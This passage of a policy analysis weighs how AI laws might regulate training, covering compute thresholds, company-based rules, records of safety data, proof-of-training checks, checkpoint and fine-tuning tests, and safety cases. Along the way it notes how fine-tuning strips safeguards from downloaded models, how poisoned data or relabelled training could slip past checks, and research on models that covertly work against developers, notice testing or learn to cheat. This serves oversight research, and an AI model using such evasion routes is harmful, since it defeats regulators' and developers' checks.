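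Because training compute is a crude indicator, a law should attach only cheap and reversible requirements to the threshold, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. Expensive or permanent requirements should depend on a more precise indicator, such as the results of those tests. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions above the threshold, including strong security for the model's parameters, if a company can drop them when tests show they are unnecessary.

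The EU AI Act mostly fits this scheme, but it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks. Heim and Koessler think this requirement is compatible with using compute as a filter if the rules under the Act base specific measures on test results.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends compute as an initial metric, but notes that better data or model design can raise capability without more compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes training compute as possibly the most attractive measure of its kind, but advises against using it alone.

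Erben and colleagues, including Heim, would use the filter to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers previous-generation models that probably don't pose systemic risks. Regulators would then review the threshold twice a year. Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold like the one Kumar and Manning tested, which moves with the largest known training run.

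They also explain why science alone can't settle where the threshold should be. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given capability takes less compute each year. Limited regulatory staff and better defenses against older capabilities are reasons to raise it. A threshold meant to find the newest models should therefore rise with their training compute, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should fall.

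Heim and Koessler's original case for having regulators count only pretraining compute has weakened. They wanted this partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and because they thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that post-training now takes 10% to 20% of total training compute. The results of o1-mini were also a large jump for a small model, at least in mathematics and programming. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, including in post-training.

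### Hooker's objection

Hooker argues that compute thresholds, as governments have set them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". None of the policies explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. To justify a threshold, lawmakers would have to know the scale at which particular dangers appear, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that. Scaling laws forecast a model's average error in predicting the next token much better than they forecast whether it will acquire a specific skill.

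The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological models about sixfold, yet according to Hooker it did not appear to present a markedly different risk from earlier models. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica-120B had some ability to work with such sequences although they were not its main training data. Even a threshold specific to one type of data could therefore cover a model of little concern and miss one with relevant skills.

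Hooker also points out that a compute threshold treats a model with safety training and one without it as equally risky if they used the same compute. Heim and Koessler would reply that both models should go on to the next stage, where tests can tell them apart. They criticise Hooker for misunderstanding what thresholds are for and for misdescribing the laws that use them. They have the better argument about the purpose of thresholds, because an initial filter doesn't need to distinguish well-behaved models from badly behaved ones if both are capable enough to warrant testing.

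Heim and Koessler's reply is less effective against the claim that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast. If capable models regularly appear below the threshold, no one has to test them, so the later stages can't correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual, but reasoning models spread within about a year of o1, faster than a legislature normally works. The EU, however, can change its threshold without passing a new Act.

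Hooker would keep a threshold but have it automatically follow a chosen percentile of the models released each year, and would combine it with an index of several measures of risk. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar moving threshold. The index could reflect safety training, which compute can't, but its scores would mostly come from tests of a finished model. A regulator could use the index to decide what to do after training, and would still need something like compute to identify a model before pretraining begins.

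### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which would assign legal duties based on properties of the developer instead of properties of the model. The duties would apply to large AI developers, for example those whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms develop models at the frontier.

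Much of their case is that training compute is hard to define. Suppose a company's largest model discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Should the second model count as a frontier model because the first one helped to create it? If a model keeps learning from its users after release, does all the compute it uses from then on count as training compute? US states could answer these questions differently, so a company might have duties for a model in one state but not in the next. A company's total spending would also need a definition, but accountants have more experience with that.

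Some risks aren't specific to any single model. An employee could sabotage safety systems or steal the methods behind a more efficient design. Dangerous tendencies may also appear while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to detect. Company-wide rules can cover security and procedures during training, whatever the model's size.

This would solve part of the timing problem. A company covered because of its spending would already have its duties when it planned the pretraining data for its next model. A regulator wouldn't have to wait until the company knew that a model would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and a late round of reinforcement learning wouldn't trigger new duties. The company's smaller models could fall under the same rules. Whether this affected the training data would still depend on what the rules required, which Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open.

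Company-based thresholds would also misclassify some companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that they may not separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business, and so may cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only spending on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would reduce that problem. But the thresholds would still miss a small company that trains a capable model cheaply, or one that starts with another developer's open model and removes its safeguards.

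California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Requiring both makes the law narrower than using either one alone. To cover a large developer's efficient small model, or a small developer's very large one, a law would have to apply when either threshold is met.

### Careless pretraining below the threshold

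Few people in this debate argue openly that a model below a compute threshold is safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest, proposing compute limits as "pause thresholds". It argues for using them as the main trigger instead of capability tests, because tests can miss unknown kinds of failure. This supports caution above the limit but doesn't show that every model below it is harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different functions that can't replace one another.

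The filter argument also makes a limited claim about models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe most of them as "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm" but accept that some could. The findings on timing and persistence affect this claim differently from the claim that models above the threshold deserve scrutiny.

For models above the threshold, these findings don't weaken the case for using compute as a filter. If Sam and colleagues' models, whose safety interventions started at different times, had all exceeded 10^25 FLOP, they would all have gone on to testing. But the tests would have to detect the differences between them. After instruction tuning, plain harmful requests would not have revealed the difference between Maini and colleagues' ordinary and safety-pretrained models, so testing would have failed even though the filter worked.

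A compute threshold can exempt a model that is easier to misuse than one it covers. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on unfiltered text, adds a few refusals in post-training, and releases the parameters for download. Another uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, filters dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, adds refusals and rephrased text to it, and keeps the parameters private. The second model used about 22% more compute, which is less than two months of growth if the compute used for leading models grows fourfold a year. The models would probably have similar general ability, and the first would be much easier to misuse. Yet under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, only the second developer would have to notify the Commission and evaluate the model for systemic risks.

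A small model, such as one trained with 10^22 FLOP, may comply with every harmful request, but it usually has little expert knowledge to offer. Ren and colleagues' results for dangerous knowledge suggest that low compute normally limits the damage even when safety work is poor, which supports using compute as a filter. The limit is weaker for a small model that has learned from a larger one or been trained mainly on a dangerous subject.

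The threshold therefore works worst just below the line, where models are nearly as capable as those above it and become more capable with each improvement in training methods. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from a model trained carelessly with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Their argument that older models probably don't pose systemic risks may be right about capability, but it doesn't account for how each developer prepared the data.

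The pretraining experiments refute the view that staying below a compute threshold indicates safety, but they don't refute the argument for using the threshold as a first filter. They do make it more serious when the filter misses a dangerous model. If post-training could reliably repair a carelessly trained model, a regulator who discovered the problem late could ask for the repair. But when the problem is dangerous knowledge from pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that safeguards added later are easy to remove once people have downloaded the parameters.

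Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend this to detect false reports, but it could also draw attention to efficient models below the threshold. It wouldn't identify carelessly trained models, since poor safety work doesn't necessarily raise benchmark scores. The Commission could still designate the first developer's model as posing systemic risk, but to do so because of careless training, it would first have to find out how the developer trained it. If the open-source exemption applies, the developer doesn't have to prepare the documentation that would describe the training data.

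## What could rules ask about training besides a compute figure?

A regulator who suspects that a developer trained a model carelessly needs to know what was in the training data and when the model saw it. Lawmakers could keep the compute threshold and also require developers to record this information, test the model during or after training, or justify a large run in advance. They could also change what the compute figure counts. OpenAI and others have published versions of some of these ideas. The rest are inferences from the experiments on safety data.

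### A record of safety interventions

A developer could keep a confidential record of each safety intervention and the tokens over which it applied. The EU's documentation duties already cover training stages and data curation, so this would be a small extension. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens, the record might contain these entries:

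| Intervention | First token | Last token | Share of the data in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sensitive biology | 0 | 16.7 trillion | applied to all of it |
| Rephrased web pages | 3.3 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 10% |
| Refusal dialogues | 10 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1% |

This option is an inference from the timing experiments. The closest published practice is a set of voluntary agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo gets training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), relevant training data and "training intervention records". If those records include token ranges, Apollo will have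 much of what a regulator would need.

Keeping the record would take little staff time, but companies treat their data mix as a trade secret. One way to protect such secrets is to use terms like Apollo's, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Zvi approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

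An accurate record would help a regulator trace a problem, such as a filter that the developer switched off for part of the run, but it can't establish that an intervention worked.

### Checking the record against the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check such claims in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A proof of training data, as they call it, is a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker that particular data produced a particular set of model weights. Their approach has five main steps:

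1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number from which software generates the starting weights and the order of the data. This makes it harder to choose an order that hides something.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the checker the data in order, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
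4. The checker measures how well each checkpoint predicts the text it has supposedly just trained on. A model temporarily remembers recent text better than other text, so if this advantage is missing, the developer may not have used that text.
5. The checker repeats selected stretches of training, starting from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next. The two should match closely, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

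The method assumes that training is nearly repeatable and that the checker can see the developer's data, code and weights. When Choi and colleagues tested it on small language models such as GPT-2, it caught many kinds of cheating, including the known attacks on similar earlier methods.

As a rough estimate at the EU threshold, suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each containing the weights and two further numbers per parameter that the training program uses. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint takes about 1.2 terabytes, and the full set takes 1.2 petabytes. Repeating the training between two consecutive checkpoints takes 10^22 FLOP, so repeating ten such stretches takes 1% of the original compute, or about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price.

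Ten repeats would be enough to catch a large lie about timing. If the developer claimed that refusals started at 20% of pretraining when they started at 60%, the record would be false for 40% of the stretches. The chance that none of ten randomly chosen stretches falls in the false part is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

Small changes are much harder to catch. If a developer secretly added 500 million tokens within a single stretch of training, repeating ten stretches would have only a 1% chance of including that one. Repeating 100 would take a tenth of the original compute and have only a 10% chance. A few hundred poisoned documents might go unnoticed even if the right stretch were repeated, because their effect on the weights could be no larger than the differences caused by hardware.

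A planned start time also complicates the use of a random seed, because the training data can't be fully shuffled if refusal examples have to start 20% of the way through training. The developer would have to declare the stages first and then use the seed to shuffle the data within each stage.

Later proposals include similar checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Four include cryptographic proof of training, which ideally would let a checker confirm a claim without seeing the data, and three include rerunning declared workloads. Some proposals also involve on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, which would be far more intrusive than current AI laws.

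### What hardware checks can confirm

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU and the revoked US order both relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. He rates 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms by how close they are to use, and puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature.

Some ways of checking compute are already available. Cloud companies keep billing records of which chips each customer used and for how long, although each company's records cover only its own services. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. Power use alone is less informative, since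 a climate simulation can also draw a lot of power for days.

Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters for floating-point operations. Ansari considers them weak evidence if a developer is dishonest, because they were designed for debugging and software can access them. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

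Even a perfect count of operations couldn't identify the training data, since the count doesn't depend on what the text is about. Hardware checks could still support an audit of the data. If a developer's record accounts for 10^25 FLOP and its cloud bills suggest 1.3 × 10^25, the regulator can ask what the rest was for. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments.

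### Safety tests during pretraining

A rule could require developers to save checkpoints at set points in pretraining and test each one. Developers could then find a problem while they could still change the remaining data, and go back to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting again.

Company safety policies already typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under an early version of OpenAI's framework, as summarised in the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute accounts for more efficient methods as well as the amount of computation.

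Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, also supports closely spaced tests. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Risk could therefore change within a threefold increase or less, and developers who test less often might not notice until later.

Testing at each doubling of compute works less well for studying when safety data enters a run. In a run of 10^25 FLOP, the last two tests would come at 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, with half of pretraining between them. If refusal data were introduced 60% of the way through pretraining, the next test would come only at the end. Testing after every fifth of the training tokens would be more informative. The case for requiring such tests by law is an inference from the timing experiments, which tested models only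 after pretraining had finished.

Requiring models to pass safety tests at each checkpoint would be a mistake. A developer that planned to introduce refusals 60% of the way through training would probably fail at 20% and 40%, even though starting late worked well in some of Sam and colleagues' experiments. Testing only the base model could also mislead, because later training can hide or reverse differences, so each checkpoint would need a short, standard round of post-training before the safety tests.

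The largest developers could afford that. Post-training the 100-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, as many as Olmo 3 used, takes 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Post-training five checkpoints would add about 1.4% to the training compute and cost roughly $95,000. Staff time and delays could cost more, especially if the developer had to stop the run to wait for results.

Tests for dangerous knowledge would be the most useful in practice. If a checkpoint taken 20% of the way through training already answers questions about sensitive biology well, the developer can improve the data filter and restart from the beginning, losing only a fifth of a full run's compute.

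### Tests of what survives fine-tuning

A rule could instead judge the finished model and let the developer choose the method. The developer or an outside assessor would fine-tune a copy, first on harmless data and then on harmful data, and measure how quickly its safeguards weaken. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for robust mitigations from signatories. A standard test that also covers open models just below the compute threshold would add to this, though the proposal is an inference from the experiments.

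The evidence is better for this option than for a rule on timing. Maini et al. and O'Brien et al. both found that fine-tuning revealed large differences between models that had looked about equally safe.

The result should be a curve rather than a single pass or fail. An assessor could report the attack success rate and scores on tests of dangerous knowledge after 10 million, 100 million and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Regulators could then see whether a safeguard fails at once or only after extensive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens, the number in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, would cost about $130 in compute at Heim and Koessler's price. Suitable harmful data and expert staff would cost far more.

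Assessors should use standard decoding to test models that anyone can download. A developer may get its safest results with SafeBeam, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the test should use the decoding method that customers will get.

Developers could train a model to resist the known test without making it more robust in general, so assessors would have to keep some of the test data secret and change it regularly. The tests would also miss behaviour that appears only after unusual fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment. They also come too late to change the pretraining data. Testing checkpoints in the same way would reduce this problem, and a poor final result can still justify keeping the weights private.

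### A safety case before a large run

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument about deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, which it defines to include training and fine-tuning.

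OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review would work. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause the affected runs if someone finds a problem that undermines the case,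 such as a new security flaw.

The technical advice concerns reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI would have people and AI agents review the training datasets, partly so that training doesn't reward cheating. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and pause a run automatically if a serious alert requires it.

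According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They therefore don't require a safety case for pretraining, and reviewing the reinforcement learning datasets can't remove dangerous knowledge already in the base model. Developers may use the same base model for several releases. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, but hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model.

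OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before it moves to external deployment. All training falls within the research stage, so this process doesn't separate pretraining either.

The safety case could be extended to pretraining, although this is an inference. The developer would explain which dangerous knowledge it planned to filter, which interventions it would use and when, and what evidence from smaller models supported the plan. It would also say which test results would lead it to stop training or change the data. A regulator could require this before training starts for any run planned to exceed the EU compute threshold. The evidence would be weaker than in a safety case for a finished model, because the large model wouldn't exist yet.

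Writing the document would probably take far fewer resources than meeting the standards in it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Stronger security caused significant costs and delays to research, and the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. These figures come from one company responding to a serious incident, so they are a poor estimate of the resources a pretraining plan would require.

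Zvi supports the guidelines but doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants companies to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A plan for pretraining would have similar limits, because a developer could filter every subject on its list and still overlook one that mattered.

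For now, the guidelines are company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses California's SB 53 and the EU rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, but only once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, which a developer can't test for before pretraining starts.

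### A different measure for the threshold

OpenAI has also proposed a different basis for deciding when developers must demonstrate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, favours thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It follows directly from the average loss per token, L, measured in natural logarithms:

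Perplexity = e^L

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Before passing a set level, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

Perplexity tracks capability more closely than training compute does, because it reflects improvements in data and methods as well as added compute. But the earlier framework's compute schedule was easier to plan around, because a developer can decide how much compute to use but can only forecast perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is also hard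 to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

An assessor could learn little about safety training from a general perplexity score, but perplexity on selected texts might help check whether a training-data filter worked. A model trained without technical biology papers should predict them less accurately than a similar model trained with them. The assessor would need a comparable unfiltered model to interpret the filtered model's score.

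### Leaving safety training out of the count

Lawmakers could also choose not to count compute used only for safety toward the legal total, so that a developer wouldn't cross a threshold by training a model to refuse harmful requests. This is the weakest option, since safety training seldom changes a model's legal class and an exemption would encourage developers to relabel other training as safety work.

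If safety training didn't count towards the legal total, a developer could label 5% of a 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP training run as safety training. The total would then fall to just under 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. A regulator would have to judge the purpose of each dataset and rely on a compute figure that it usually can't verify either.

Lawmakers could limit the abuse by capping the exemption at 1% of the total and applying it only to listed kinds of data, such as refusals. The exemption could then never bring a model trained with more than about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU threshold. But an exemption that small would be far less than the 30% estimation error the EU permits, and would hardly be worth the extra paperwork.

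### Should a rule fix the timing?

A stricter rule could specify when safety data must enter training, for example by requiring refusals and rephrased text from the start of pretraining. The current evidence is too weak to support such a rule, because it comes mainly from a few small models that Sam and colleagues trained, each with about 1/1,600 of the compute at the EU threshold.

The best start time that Sam and colleagues found also depends on how the model generates text. They explain that standard decoding favours robustness, while SafeBeam favours models that the developer can easily steer towards safe answers. A regulator would have to decide which property mattered more before knowing how people would use the model. Even for open models, where standard decoding is more relevant, the differences between start times are too small to justify a legal deadline.

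A fixed rule could also discourage better methods. Tice and colleagues found that a short, concentrated addition late in training worked better for some of their base models. If a developer found the same for a large model, it might be unable to use that method without breaking the rule.

This objection doesn't apply in the same way to records or fine-tuning tests, since neither assumes that a particular start time is best. It does weaken the case for detailed records, because if timing turns out to matter little in large models, recording token ranges will mostly add paperwork. That burden is tolerable for the few companies that train above 10^25 FLOP, but hard to justify for every small developer.

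Records from companies wouldn't settle the question either, because their models differ in size, data and post-training as well as in timing. A controlled experiment would be more informative. Training three models for each of four start times, at 10^24 FLOP per run, would cost about $8.4 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. Each run would use about 160 times as much compute as one of Sam and colleagues' runs. The repeats would show how much of the difference between start times was due to chance.
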